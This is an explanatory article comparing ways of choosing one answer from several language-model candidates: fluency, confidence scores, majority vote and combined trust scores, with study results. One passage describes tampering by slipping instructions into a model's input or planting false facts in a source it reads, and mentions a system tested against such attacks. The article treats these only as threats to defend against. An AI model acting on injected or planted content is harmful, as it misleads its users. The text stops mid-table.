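# Choosing one answer from several: combined trust scores compared with fluency, confidence and majority vote

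## The task: one output from many candidates

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token at random according to a set of probabilities. The same model can therefore give different answers to the same question. Many systems make use of this by collecting several responses, from one model or from several, and returning one to the user. Each response is called a candidate, and the rule or program that picks one is called a selector.

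Suppose a visitor asks a museum's online assistant whether the museum opens on 26 December. The system generates five responses. Three give the normal opening hours, one gives afternoon hours only, and one correctly states that the museum is closed all day. The visitor sees the correct answer only if the selector picks that one response.

Such a system can use four main kinds of rule to choose its output. Selecting by fluency score returns the candidate whose wording is most probable under a language model. Raw confidence is the model's own estimate that it is right, read from its probabilities or requested in words, with no outside check. A majority vote returns the most frequent answer, even if it has less than half the votes; when the votes are samples from one model, researchers call this self-consistency. A combined trust score adds a candidate's support from evidence and its agreement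 with the other candidates, then subtracts drift, which is how far the candidate would move the conversation away from what it has already settled.

In the museum example, a majority vote returns the normal hours, which are wrong. A trust score could select the one correct answer by checking each candidate against the museum's holiday notice, provided it gives the notice more weight than the three agreeing responses. If the notice were last year's, the same score would select a wrong answer.

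### Oracle accuracy

Any selector has a ceiling, and the candidates set it. Oracle accuracy is the share of questions on which at least one candidate is correct. The name refers to an imaginary selector, the oracle, that recognises a correct candidate whenever there is one. An invented set of four arithmetic questions, with three candidates each, shows the idea:

| Question | Right answer | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Candidate 3 | Majority vote | Right answer in the pool? |
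| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 12 | 15 | 12 | 12 | 12 (right) | Yes |
| B | 7 | 9 | 9 | 7 | 9 (wrong) | Yes |
| C | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 (right) | Yes |
| D | 18 | 20 | 24 | 20 | 20 (wrong) | No |

Always returning the first candidate scores 25% here, majority vote scores 50%, and oracle accuracy is 75%. A better selector could help on question B, where the vote misses a correct candidate. No selector can help on question D, because none of the candidates is correct. The vote is already right on question A, so a selector that overrides it there would introduce an error.

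*LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) states the ceiling on a selector's accuracy formally. Let H(x) equal 1 if the pool for question x contains a correct candidate, and 0 otherwise. Let Y(x) equal 1 if the selector's pick is correct, and 0 otherwise. Then Y(x) ≤ H(x) for every question, so the selector's average accuracy cannot exceed the average of H, which is the oracle accuracy. A better selector can get closer to this ceiling but cannot raise it, because that requires new candidates. The argument does not assume that the candidates are independent.

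A related measure is the share of the gap that a selector recovers. In the table, the oracle gets two more questions right than the first candidate, and the vote gets one of those two right, so it recovers half the gap. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) uses this share to find what limits a system. A large gap with low recovery means the selector is the problem, while high recovery means that further progress has to come from better candidates.

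### How often selectors miss a right answer

Repeated sampling quickly raises the chance that at least one candidate is correct, which limits how accurate any selection method can be. If a model answers a question correctly with probability q on each try, that chance after k tries is 1 − (1 − q)^k, or about 89% when q = 0.2 and k = 10. But if the same model gives one particular wrong answer half the time, that answer will usually win a majority vote, and drawing more samples makes its win more likely.

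In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 samples per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on 128 problems from the MATH benchmark. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, the share of problems with at least one correct sample rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the accuracy of answers chosen by majority voting or a trained scoring model rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. Extra samples helped more when software could check each candidate. On a benchmark of real software faults, where test suites do the checking, another model solved 15.9% of the faults with one try and 56% with 250.

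The gap is smaller for newer models. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) gave three open reasoning models 150 competition-mathematics questions and drew 16 responses per question. The majority vote was right 78.4% of the time, and at least one response was right 87.7% of the time. When the vote was wrong, a right answer was among the responses in 43% of cases (95% confidence interval 32% to 56%), and a perfect selector could have corrected those errors. In the remaining cases, as in question D, no response was right.

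Pools from several different models have larger gaps, at least on paper. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RE-PRESENT*, asked five models of seven to nine billion parameters the same multiple-choice questions. On disputed questions, where at most three of the five models agreed, they compared several rules:

- picking a model at random: 40.2% correct
- taking the most confident model: 48.5%
- majority vote: 49.4%
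- the oracle: 89.6%

The last figure overstates the quality of the candidate pool. *INFUSER* (2026) excludes pure multiple-choice tests from its any-candidate-correct figures because many guesses over a few options will include the right one by luck. Five blind guesses among four options include the right letter about 76% of the time. A good part of the 40-point gap on disputed questions may therefore come from lucky guesses rather than knowledge a selector could use.

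Pooling models can also lower accuracy. In *Wavering Oracles* (2026), the best single model in one group reached 78.8%, while a vote across the group reached 73.7%. The vote was lower because weak models counted as much as strong ones and because ties were scored as errors. Oracle accuracy was 90.3%. A selector trained on other questions reached 79.7%, six points above the vote but less than one point above the best single model. Tests of a selector over several models should therefore compare it with both the best single model and the vote.

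In some pools, selection can barely improve accuracy. In *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity*, Hu (2026) drew five candidates per question from one model. On programming problems, the first candidate was right 72.3% of the time and the oracle 84.1%. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, the gap was only three points, because all five candidates gave the same letter in 87.5% of the pools. When Hu had a language model choose among those candidates, it corrected 5 wrong answers but changed 15 right ones to wrong ones.

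Selectors pass over available correct answers in large part because errors repeat. *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026) examined models that plan multi-step workflows. With GPT-4o-mini, there were 18 tasks on which one sampling method produced a correct plan and the vote rejected it. The correct plan came within two votes of the winner in only one of the 18, so a few more samples would not have reversed most of these results. With another model, two different ways of generating plans produced the same wrong winner on 14 of the 15 tasks where both votes failed. Samples or models that go wrong on the same questions, often in the same way, have correlated errors. These errors weaken every rule that treats agreement as evidence, including the agreement part of a trust score.

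### More right answers, better warnings, resistance to tampering

People who call a selector "better" or "more robust" may mean any of three things, and a good result on one does not imply a good result on the others.

The simplest aim is to get more correct answers. A test of this runs competing selectors on the same candidates and counts how often each picks a correct one.

Another aim is to detect when the chosen answer is wrong, so that the system can abstain, either by returning no answer or by passing the question to a person. Abstaining can raise the accuracy of the returned answers even if the system gets no better at choosing among candidates. In *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (2026), a model's grades were right 70.4% of the time. When the researchers set aside the 40% of grades with the lowest confidence and left the rest unchanged, about 90%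 of the remaining grades were right.

Calibration belongs to this second aim. A confidence score is well calibrated if its values match success rates. For example, about 80% of answers with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. If fewer are, the score is overconfident. In the grading experiment, the confidence that the model stated in words was higher than its accuracy, particularly in the middle of the scale. Confidence based on how consistently the model gave the same grade was closer to its accuracy. The usual summary measure, expected calibration error, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence.

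A well-calibrated confidence score can still be useless for choosing among answers to the same question. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) explains why with a thought experiment. A model gets easy questions right 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time. A score of 0.95 for every answer to an easy question and 0.05 for every answer to a hard one is perfectly calibrated. But all the candidates for a given question have the same score, so it can't help choose between them. The paper's measurements on nine models support this. The confidence measure with the lowest calibration error, a yes-or-no self-rating, gave the right answer the higher score in only 52.2% of pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question. A measure with six times the calibration error did so in 62.3% of pairs and was also the most useful for weighting votes.

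Even within error detection, the ranking of signals can depend on the test used. On 50 GPQA questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that agreement among repeated samples correlated best with correctness, while stated confidence was more useful for choosing which answers to withhold. With so few questions, these differences could be due to chance. No signal was reliable enough to be the sole basis for abstaining.

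The remaining aim is resistance to tampering. An attacker can compromise a candidate by controlling one of the models, slipping instructions into its input, or altering a source it reads. In the museum example, someone might plant false opening hours on a web page that the assistant consults. Testing resistance means staging such attacks and counting how often the attacker's content reaches the final answer. This count is a poor measure of ordinary accuracy, because an assistant that replied "please ask at the desk" to every question would defeat every such attack without helping any visitor.

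### How combined scores developed

Combined scores need a way to compare texts by meaning, and most rely on entailment. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "The museum is closed from 24 to 26 December" entails "The museum is closed on 26 December", but not the reverse. A text can also contradict another ("The museum opens at ten on 26 December") or be neutral towards it ("The museum has a café"). Small language models trained for this purpose take two texts and output a probability for each of the three relations. These probabilities indicate whether two candidates agree, or whether a piece of evidence supports a claim. They are only estimates, and these models also make mistakes.

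*Quantifying Uncertainty in Answers from Any Language Model and Enhancing Their Trustworthiness* (Chen and Mueller, 2023) introduced BSDetector, an early combined score. BSDetector samples five further responses to the question and uses an entailment model to check whether they contradict the original answer. It then asks the language model two follow-up questions about whether that answer is correct. The final score is a weighted average of consistency and self-assessment. It includes self-assessment because a model may produce the same nonsense every time, which a consistency check cannot catch.

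Chen and Mueller tested error detection and answer selection separately, and a score that detected errors well improved selection only slightly. On trivia questions with an older OpenAI model, a randomly chosen right answer scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one about 83% of the time. Using the same score to pick the best of five answers raised accuracy from 69.8% to 70.5%. The 69.8% baseline was the accuracy of a single answer, not a majority vote.

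*TrustScore* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) adds outside evidence to a consistency check. The consistency check puts the model's answer in a multiple-choice question with false alternatives, then repeats this with new alternatives to see whether the model ever picks a different option. A separate check retrieves facts from a knowledge base and uses an entailment model to test whether they support the answer. For answers from GPT-3.5, the evidence check correlated more strongly with human judgements of correctness than the consistency check did (0.449 compared with 0.353), and combining the two raised the correlation to 0.484. However, TrustScore rates one answer at a time, and Zheng and colleagues did not use it to choose among candidates.

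Jamshidi, Nikanjam and colleagues (June 2026) applied the idea to long conversations under attack in *Game-Theoretic Multi-Agent Control for Robust Contextual Reasoning in LLMs*. In their system, GT-MCP, three different models answer at every turn. Each candidate answer gets a trust score that combines a grounding score (how well the claims already accepted in the conversation support it), an agreement score and a drift score. The system returns the candidate with the highest total, and only that candidate can enter the conversation's memory. Jamshidi and colleagues write that GT-MCP is therefore "more robust" than a selector that uses fluency, raw confidence or majority agreement.

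Jamshidi and colleagues base that conclusion on the design of their scoring rule and state it before reporting any results. Their experiments compare the rule with a majority vote, but not with a selector that uses fluency or raw confidence. They also measure how often attacks succeed, not how often the answers are right, and they note that grounding and agreement do not guarantee correctness when the accepted context is incomplete or noisy. The conclusion is plausible for one kind of robustness and untested for the others. It remains open whether a combined score would still do best if all four rules chose from the same candidates and right answers were counted as well as blocked attacks.

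## Choosing by fluency or by the model's own confidence

Before a language model writes each token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A selector can use these probabilities to score the finished candidates and return the highest-scoring one. Fluency scores use only the probabilities of the tokens that the model wrote. Confidence scores use the probabilities of all tokens in the vocabulary at each step, or the model's reply to a question about its own answer.

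### How the scores work

Suppose a candidate has n tokens, and the model gave them probabilities p₁ to pₙ, each conditional on the question and the text so far. The usual fluency score is the mean log-probability:

mean log-probability = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

Perplexity is exp(−mean log-probability). The candidate with the highest mean log-probability always has the lowest perplexity, so the two measures pick the same winner.

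Dividing by n (length normalisation) can change that winner. Every extra token lowers the total log-probability, so a selector that uses the total tends to return short answers. Here are two candidates for the museum question, with invented probabilities:

| | "Closed." | "It is open from ten until five." |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens | 2 | 8 |
| Token probabilities | 0.5 and 0.6 | 0.8 each |
| Probability of the whole text | 0.30 | 0.17 |
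| Total log-probability | −1.20 | −1.79 |
| Mean log-probability | −0.60 | −0.22 |
| Perplexity | 1.83 | 1.25 |

Choosing by the total gives the right answer, "Closed.", while choosing by the mean gives the longer, wrong one. With other numbers, the result could easily be reversed. Normalising removes the penalty on length, but long texts contain many tokens that are almost certain given what precedes them, such as the ends of words and stock phrases, which raise the mean.

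Entropy takes in the tokens that the model did not choose. At one step it is −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ, summed over the vocabulary, and a selector averages it over the steps and returns the candidate with the lowest value. Self-certainty, which Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, proposed as a selection score, measures how far each distribution is from one in which all V tokens in the vocabulary are equally likely:

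self-certainty at one step = −(1/V) × Σ log(V × pⱼ)

The value is zero for a uniform distribution and grows as the probability concentrates on fewer tokens. The candidate's score is the average of this value over its steps.

An example with a vocabulary of four tokens shows how the measures differ. Suppose the chosen token has probability 0.7. If the other three have 0.1 each, the entropy is 0.94 and the self-certainty is 0.43. If they have 0.28, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is 0.70 and the self-certainty is 1.32. The log-probability of the chosen token is the same in both cases. Self-certainty changes most because it weights every token equally, so tokens with probabilities near zero have a large effect.

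These measures can disagree about which of two choices is more confident. *Confidence, Not Perplexity* (2025) compares two tokens that both have probability 0.4. The next most likely token has probability 0.39 in the first case and 0.1 in the second, and the paper counts the second choice as more certain. Entropy can rank the first choice as more certain, because in the second case half of the probability is spread over other, less likely tokens.

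The remaining two scores need an extra request. For stated confidence, the system asks the model for a number, such as a percentage or a mark out of ten. This works even when the provider of a model returns only text. The alternative is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is correct, and read the probabilities of the two possible replies:

P(True) = p("True") / (p("True") + p("False"))

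### The case for these rules

Fluency, entropy and self-certainty take almost no extra computation, since the model has already computed the probabilities while writing. They need no second model or training data. They also work when no two candidates match. A majority vote needs answers that software can easily compare, such as numbers or letters, but two correct computer programs or two good summaries will rarely be identical.

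Some evidence suggests that the scores are useful. In *ReThinker* (2026), a system for scientific questions, correct answers clustered at lower perplexity. Its selector initially made 141 correct picks. A second round of selection guided by perplexity raised that total by seven, while a second round without perplexity lowered it.

The benefit of choosing by the model's own confidence depends on the task. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) compared selection by the model's own log-probability with a majority vote over 32 samples, using only questions that had both right and wrong samples. On Countdown, a number puzzle, the two methods did almost equally well (75.7% correct for log-probability and 75.3% for the vote). On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, log-probability was right 63.1% of the time and the vote 75.4%.

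### Self-certainty compared with perplexity and voting

Kang and colleagues ran the most direct test of using these scores to choose an answer. They drew 64 responses per question from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, applied each rule to the same pools of 4 to 64 candidates, and averaged the results over five repetitions. The table gives the percentage of correct picks from the largest pool, which was 32 candidates for LiveBench-Math and 64 for the others. "First answer" means taking the first response that contains an answer.

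| Benchmark | First answer | Lowest perplexity | Highest self-certainty | Majority vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LiveBench-Math (recent mathematics questions) | 17.7 | 18.3 | 22.0 | 26.3 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 82.1 | 87.8 | 88.9 | 91.0 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 49.1 | 52.0 | 56.7 | 63.4 |
| CRUXEval-O (predicting a program's output) | 42.9 | 45.1 | 45.8 | 50.4 |

On every benchmark, self-certainty beat perplexity, and the majority vote beat self-certainty by two to seven points. The order was the same for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to write long chains of reasoning. In a single run on mid-level MATH problems with 64 candidates, self-certainty reached 84.1% and the vote 87.6%.

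Selection by perplexity gained little from a larger pool of candidates. In Kang and colleagues' results, its accuracy rose by less than a point on GSM8K and CRUXEval-O between the smaller and larger pools, and fell on the other two benchmarks. On MATH, as the pool grew from 8 candidates to 64, perplexity's accuracy fell from 53.3% to 52.0%, while self-certainty's rose from 54.6% to 56.7% and the vote's from 58.6% to 63.4%. Perplexity's accuracy probably fell because this kind of selector picks the candidate with the best score, and a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong answer that scores unusually well. Self-certainty has this weakness too, as Kang and colleagues acknowledge, but to a lesser degree.

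Two further measurements suggest why self-certainty did better. Longer responses tended to get higher confidence scores on all the other measures, while self-certainty was nearly independent of length. Responses that never reached an answer also got high confidence scores from perplexity, as many of them repeated themselves and repetition is easy to predict. Kang and colleagues excluded responses without an answer before selecting, so the figures in the table don't include this kind of failure. A system that produces open-ended text may have no such filter.

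The case for self-certainty is strongest in code generation, because a vote over whole programs is impossible. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, choosing by self-certainty beat generating a single response from the most probable token at each step. This was true for both Llama and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the advantage grew with the size of the pool. Oracle accuracy was still far higher. On tasks with short answers, Kang and colleagues got their best results by using self-certainty to weight votes, which makes it part of a combined rule.

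### Easy questions and right answers

Much of the information in these scores is about the question, which is the same for all the candidate answers. Kang and colleagues found that average self-certainty fell as problems got harder, for both right and wrong responses. Taubenfeld and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a thought experiment in which a score separates easy questions from hard ones but doesn't help choose an answer to either.

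Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured the two abilities separately in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, using five reasoning models on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. For the first, they counted how often a right response scored higher than a wrong response to the same question. For the second, they took pairs of questions and counted how often the question the model answered correctly more often also had the higher average score. Guessing would give 50% on both.

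| Score, averaged over the whole response | Right above wrong, same question | Easier above harder question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gap between the most probable and the 20th most probable token | 61.5% | 74.0% |
| Self-certainty (over the 20 most probable tokens) | 61.5% | 73.3% |
| Negative entropy | 53.2% | 66.4% |
| Log-probability of the most probable token | 52.8% | 65.9% |

Only the middle column matters for choosing an answer. In that column, the last two scores are barely better than guessing on average, but the results differ widely between models. Self-certainty put the right response first in 67% of cases for Qwen3-8B but in only 53% for GPT-OSS-20B.

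This weakness is easy to miss because researchers often test confidence scores by pooling the responses to all questions and measuring how well a score separates right from wrong. In Zhou and colleagues' data, 99% of the pairs in such a pool came from different questions. The token-gap score got 80% of the pooled pairs right but only 58% of the pairs from the same question. A high pooled figure is therefore weak evidence that a score will choose well among candidates.

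Part of the advantage between questions comes from questions that a model always gets right or always gets wrong. When Zhou and colleagues removed these, the between-question figure for the token gap fell from 74.0% to 66.6%, and its lead over the same-question figure was no longer statistically clear. The same-question figure did not change because it never included those questions.

A selector's performance also depends on which part of the response it scores. When comparing answers to the same question, the token gap performed close to guessing over the opening of a response. The signal got stronger towards the end and reached 63% on the tokens of the final answer alone.

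### Whether the scores depend on the reasoning

If confidence scores measured sound reasoning, breaking the links between the steps of a solution should make them choose worse. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Reasoning or Fluency?*, tested this with three small models on five reasoning benchmarks. They drew ten samples per question and selected one by self-certainty, log-likelihood or entropy. Then they kept the candidates the same and changed how they computed the scores:

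- They masked the earlier steps, so that the model scored each step without access to the ones before it. In a harsher version they masked the question as well.
- They shuffled the sentences of each solution.
- They had Qwen2.5-0.5B, a much smaller model, compute the scores.

Kim and Kim report that selection accuracy fell by less than 1% on average, and they conclude that the scores mainly reflect local fluency and familiar patterns. Their main tables show larger losses. These are the average percentages of correct picks over the five benchmarks:

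| How the scores were computed | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Phi-3.5-mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original text and model | 51.8 | 32.0 | 32.4 |
| Earlier steps masked | 50.0 | 29.7 | 32.1 |
| Earlier steps and question masked | 49.4 | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Sentences shuffled | 50.1 | 30.1 | 34.6 |
| Smaller scoring model | 46.7 | 28.3 | 30.7 |

Masking lowered accuracy by up to 3.7 points on average, and using the smaller scoring model lowered it by up to 5.1. On GPQA-Diamond's graduate-level science questions, Qwen's accuracy fell from 52.0% to 42.9% with the harsher masking and to 32.8% with the smaller scoring model. Kim and Kim's text gives the drop with the smaller model as 3.9 points, but these figures show a drop of 19.2.

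The main tables may be wrong. They list Qwen at 36% on GSM8K, while the appendix gives about 96% for the same model, benchmark and scores. The appendix is more believable because it agrees with a separate table in the paper that averages self-certainty results over the three models. Averaged over all models, benchmarks and scores, the appendix figures show a loss of about 1.2 points from shuffling and 1.6 points from the smaller scoring model, close to what Kim and Kim claim. The appendix has no matching results for masking, so the evidence there depends on the doubtful tables.

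Stable accuracy is also weak evidence when the choice of candidate hardly matters. Kim and Kim tested paraphrased and shortened solutions only with Qwen on MATH-500, where selection was right about 96% of the time. Almost any pick from those pools would be correct, so even a useless score would look robust. This may explain why they found the opening of a solution sufficient for selection, while Zhou and colleagues found that openings give almost no information about which answer to a question is right.

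At the other extreme, a selector that is no better than chance has no advantage for shuffling to remove. Kim and Kim give only one random baseline, 23.9% for Phi on GPQA-Diamond. The selector's accuracy there is 21.7% in the main tables, and shuffling the sentences raised it to 27.8%.

Kim and Kim also propose a replacement score, which subtracts half of the masked self-certainty from the ordinary self-certainty to isolate the links between steps. They report that it selects answers slightly better than self-certainty does, but in their table it is 0.05 to 1.3 points worse on all five benchmarks when the solutions are intact.

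The results still support the narrower finding that most of what these scores detect does not depend on whether one step follows from another. A model with half a billion parameters, which struggles with multi-step logic, chose almost as well as the models that wrote the solutions, and putting the sentences in random order reduced performance by only about a point. The scores may still carry some information about correctness, as the 61.5% for self-certainty in Zhou and colleagues' study suggests.

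### Asking the model to check its own answer

P(True) has an advantage over fluency because it is based on a question about correctness, while fluency measures how likely the text is. In *Score × Decoder*, Cheng, Lin and Yang (2026) compared P(True) with three scores computed from token probabilities, using 100 candidates per MATH500 problem from two versions of Qwen3-1.7B. P(True) was the best of the four at ranking right candidates above wrong ones. Perplexity was weak on the base version and almost useless on the version trained for chat.

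The gain requires the model to read every candidate again. It also depends on prompt details unrelated to the problem. On the base model, the share of problems where the top-ranked candidate was right varied by about nine percentage points depending on the filler text before the verdict, and a countdown from 50 to 1 did best. Cheng and colleagues tested only one small model on mathematics, so the ranking of the four scores may not hold elsewhere.

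It already varies across the tasks and models in Phalod (2026), *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, which covers five models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. Phalod measured error detection, meaning how often a correctly answered question had a higher score than a wrongly answered one. These are the results for the strongest model, Qwen-7B:

| Score | ARC-Challenge (school science) | TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) |
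| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean log-probability | 56% | 59% |
| Total log-probability | 75% | 74% |
| P(True) | 89% | 67% |

On the science questions, P(True) clearly improved results enough to justify the extra pass. On the misconceptions, the total log-probability did better without an extra pass. For the smallest model, TinyLlama-1.1B, P(True) was right in only 36% of pairs on TruthfulQA, which is worse than guessing. Phalod suggests that a model may detect a slip in fragile reasoning but not a false answer that is fluent, though the experiment cannot confirm this. The total log-probability also beat the mean in eight of the ten combinations of model and question set, so length normalisation is not a safe default for short answers.

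Another weakness of marks out of ten is that too many candidates get full marks. In *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026), models rated their own programs one at a time. For one problem, 12 of 16 programs got 10 out of 10, although only four were correct. For another, the only correct program got 8 and a wrong one got 10.

Comparing candidates in pairs worked better. The model rates two candidates side by side, a win counts for more when the gap between their ratings is large, and later rounds match candidates with similar records. With GPT-OSS-20B on CodeContests, a set of competition programming problems, this raised accuracy from 66.1% to 73.3%. Singh and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Flash write eight fixes for each of 300 real software faults. Taking the first fix solved 26.3% of the faults, rating each fix alone solved 28.3%, and comparing pairs solved 33.3%. The method needs at least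 as many extra model calls as there are candidates, so it lacks the main attraction of confidence scores, which take little extra computation.

None of these comparisons includes a majority vote. *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) does include one, and found that self-checking was less accurate. Three small models each answered mathematics problems four times. When a model's answers differed, the same model judged whether the solution behind each one was sound, and a fixed rule could then overturn the vote. Accuracy fell by 3.3 points on GSM8K, 2.3 on MATH-500 and 2.2 on JEEBench, a set of engineering entrance questions, though the JEEBench drop could be due to chance. When a much larger model judged the same candidates with the same prompt and rule, accuracy rose by 5.0, 5.9 and 3.5 points respectively.

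A vote is already evidence, so a verdict has to outweigh it to change the choice. On GSM8K, an answer with three of the four votes was right 77.8% of the time, and an answer with one vote was right 9.7% of the time. The odds of being right differ by a factor of about 32, so a "sound" verdict must be about 32 times as likely for a right answer as for a wrong one to justify overturning a three-to-one vote. When the models checked themselves, it was 1.6 times as likely, which is only enough to break a tie. With the larger judge, it was 47.5 times as likely.

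### Well-written wrong answers

When these rules fail, the user typically gets a wrong answer that reads well and has a high score. One cause is averaging over tokens. Suppose a solution has 500 tokens, 499 of them with probability 0.95 and one, a wrong digit, with probability 0.01. Its perplexity is 1.062. A solution without the wrong digit, but with probability 0.94 for every token, has a perplexity of 1.064, so the rule picks the solution with the error.

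In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) prove a related result about copying strings of zeros and ones, which applies to most language models of the current design. If such a model copies some endless string confidently and correctly at every length, then for every sufficiently large length there is another string that it copies wrongly with almost as low a perplexity. In their experiments, models that could copy a long row of zeros increasingly failed, as the row grew, to copy the same row with a one at the end. Perplexity averages over all the digits, so an error in a single digit barely changes it. The paper is about choosing between models, but a selector that ranks candidate answers by perplexity takes the same kind of average.

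The form of the text also affects the score. In all five of Zhou and colleagues' models, digits, mathematical symbols and punctuation had higher average certainty than ordinary words, and the later pieces of a word had higher certainty than the first. A candidate with more formulas or formatting can therefore score higher whether or not it is right. Removing the later pieces of words from the average did not reliably improve the ranking.

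Self-checks fail in a different way, because the misreading that produced an answer can also lead the model to approve it. In one problem from Agrawal and colleagues, a girl earns four dollars each time she mows the lawn, after the first four mowings. The model quoted this condition word for word during its check, then approved a solution that paid her for every mowing. Agrawal and colleagues examined 41 such checks, on problems they had altered so that the obvious method gave a wrong answer. In 83% of them, the model discussed the altered condition and still approved the solution that misused it.

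## Choosing by majority vote, and measuring agreement between texts

Fluency and confidence scores rate each candidate by itself, while a majority vote compares the candidates' answers with each other. Comparing answers is easy when they are numbers or multiple-choice letters, but for free text the system has to estimate how close two candidates are in meaning.

### The self-consistency procedure

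Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced self-consistency as an alternative to greedy decoding, in which a model writes one response by taking the most probable token at each step. The procedure has four steps:

1. Prompt the model to write out its reasoning before its answer, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting.
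2. Draw m responses to the same prompt, with enough randomness for the reasoning to vary. Wang and colleagues drew 40.
3. Extract the final answer from each response and ignore the reasoning. For arithmetic, their program took the first number after the words "The answer is".
4. Return the answer that occurs most often.

If the extracted answers are a₁ to aₘ, the rule is:

chosen answer = the a that maximises Σ 1(aᵢ = a)

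Here 1(aᵢ = a) equals 1 when response i gives answer a, and 0 otherwise.

One of the paper's examples is about a cyclist who makes two stops on a 60-mile trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. The question is how far apart the stops are. With greedy decoding, Google's PaLM-540B subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. One sampled response subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60. Another worked out that the second stop was at mile 45 and subtracted 20. Both reached the right answer, 25, so they count as two votes for the same answer although their reasoning differs.

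On the GSM8K word problems, self-consistency raised the accuracy of three models that are now far out of date: PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%, LaMDA-137B from 17.1% to 27.7%, and UL2-20B from 4.1% to 7.3%. Five or ten samples usually gave most of the gain. Wang and colleagues also had LaMDA answer each question greedily under 40 orderings of the examples in its prompt, then took a vote. That reached only 19.2%, so most of the benefit came from sampling different lines of reasoning.

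### How a right answer can win with a minority of the votes

When there are only two possible answers, a majority vote helps if each voter is right more than half the time. This is Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, and it assumes that the voters err independently. If each is right 60% of the time, a vote of three is right 65% of the time, a vote of 11 about 75%, and a vote of 101 about 98%. If each is right 40% of the time, voting hurts, and a vote of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

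With more than two possible answers, the right one does not need half the votes. It only needs more than any single wrong answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the case of a model that is right 30% of the time and still wins the vote because its wrong answers are diverse. Two invented questions show how much depends on this:

| | Question E | Question F |
| --- | --- | --- |
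| Chance that one sample is right | 30% | 30% |
| Wrong answers | fourteen, at 5% each | one at 45%, five at 5% each |
| Chance that a vote of 40 is right | over 95% | about 11% |
| Chance that a vote of 200 is right | almost 100% | under 1% |

Wang and colleagues hypothesize that most reasoning problems resemble question E. The many possible mistakes usually lead to different answers, while sound arguments all lead to the same one. Question F is the kind of problem where most of the wrong samples make the same tempting error.

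### What more samples converge on

Drawing more samples gives a better estimate of which answer the model is most likely to give. In *Best-of-∞*, Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2026) prove that a majority vote with unlimited samples returns that answer with probability 1, assuming that the model has a finite number of possible answers and that one is more probable than any other. They call it the "true majority" answer, but "true" refers only to the model's own probabilities, and the theorem holds whether or not the answer is correct.

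The accuracy of a majority vote with unlimited samples is therefore the share of questions on which the model's most frequent answer is right. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* lists steady improvement with more samples as a property of self-consistency. This is true for questions like E but false for questions like F, so the overall trend depends on the mix of questions.

Komiyama and colleagues use the theorem to save computation. Their program draws samples one at a time and stops when it has strong enough evidence that the leading answer is the model's most probable one. It may stop after three matching answers, but it keeps sampling if the answers are split. On MATH-500 with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, an average of three samples per problem matched the accuracy of a fixed ten, and an average of about ten matched a fixed hundred. The method reaches the accuracy of an unlimited vote with fewer samples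 but does not raise it.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, measured the limit on 13 open models of 3 to 20 billion parameters and five benchmarks. Increasing the number of samples from 2 to 30 raised the vote's accuracy by only 0.3 to 1.3 points. On GSM8K, a single sample was right 34.3% of the time and at least one of 30 samples was right on 54.4% of the questions, but voting gained almost none of that difference. They also predicted the vote's accuracy from estimates of how often each model gave each answer to each question. These predictions were off by about half a point on average.

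These gains are much smaller than Wang and colleagues', probably because the prompt asked for the answer first and a short explanation afterwards, so most models had no reasoning to vary before they answered. Two of the models reason first whatever the prompt, and their accuracy rose by 7.2 and 2.8 points between one sample and 30. For the other models, the change was between −1.0 and +1.0 points. Fortuna and Bertalanič also raised the sampling temperature of Qwen2.5-7B, but this did not make up for the missing reasoning. More questions had at least one right answer among the samples, but the vote was no more accurate because most of the added variety was in wrong answers.

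The same limit applies to rough numerical estimates, which a system averages because two samples rarely match exactly. The expected squared error of an average of N samples is b² + σ²/N, where b is the model's systematic error on the question and σ² is the variance between samples. More samples reduce only the second term. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that b² made up about 87% of the squared error on order-of-magnitude estimation questions, so even unlimited sampling could remove only about 13%.

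### Voting on hard questions with small models

A vote can lower the chance of a right answer on most questions and still raise average accuracy. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 samples for each of the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions from two small models. The table compares a vote over 64 samples with a single sample:

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
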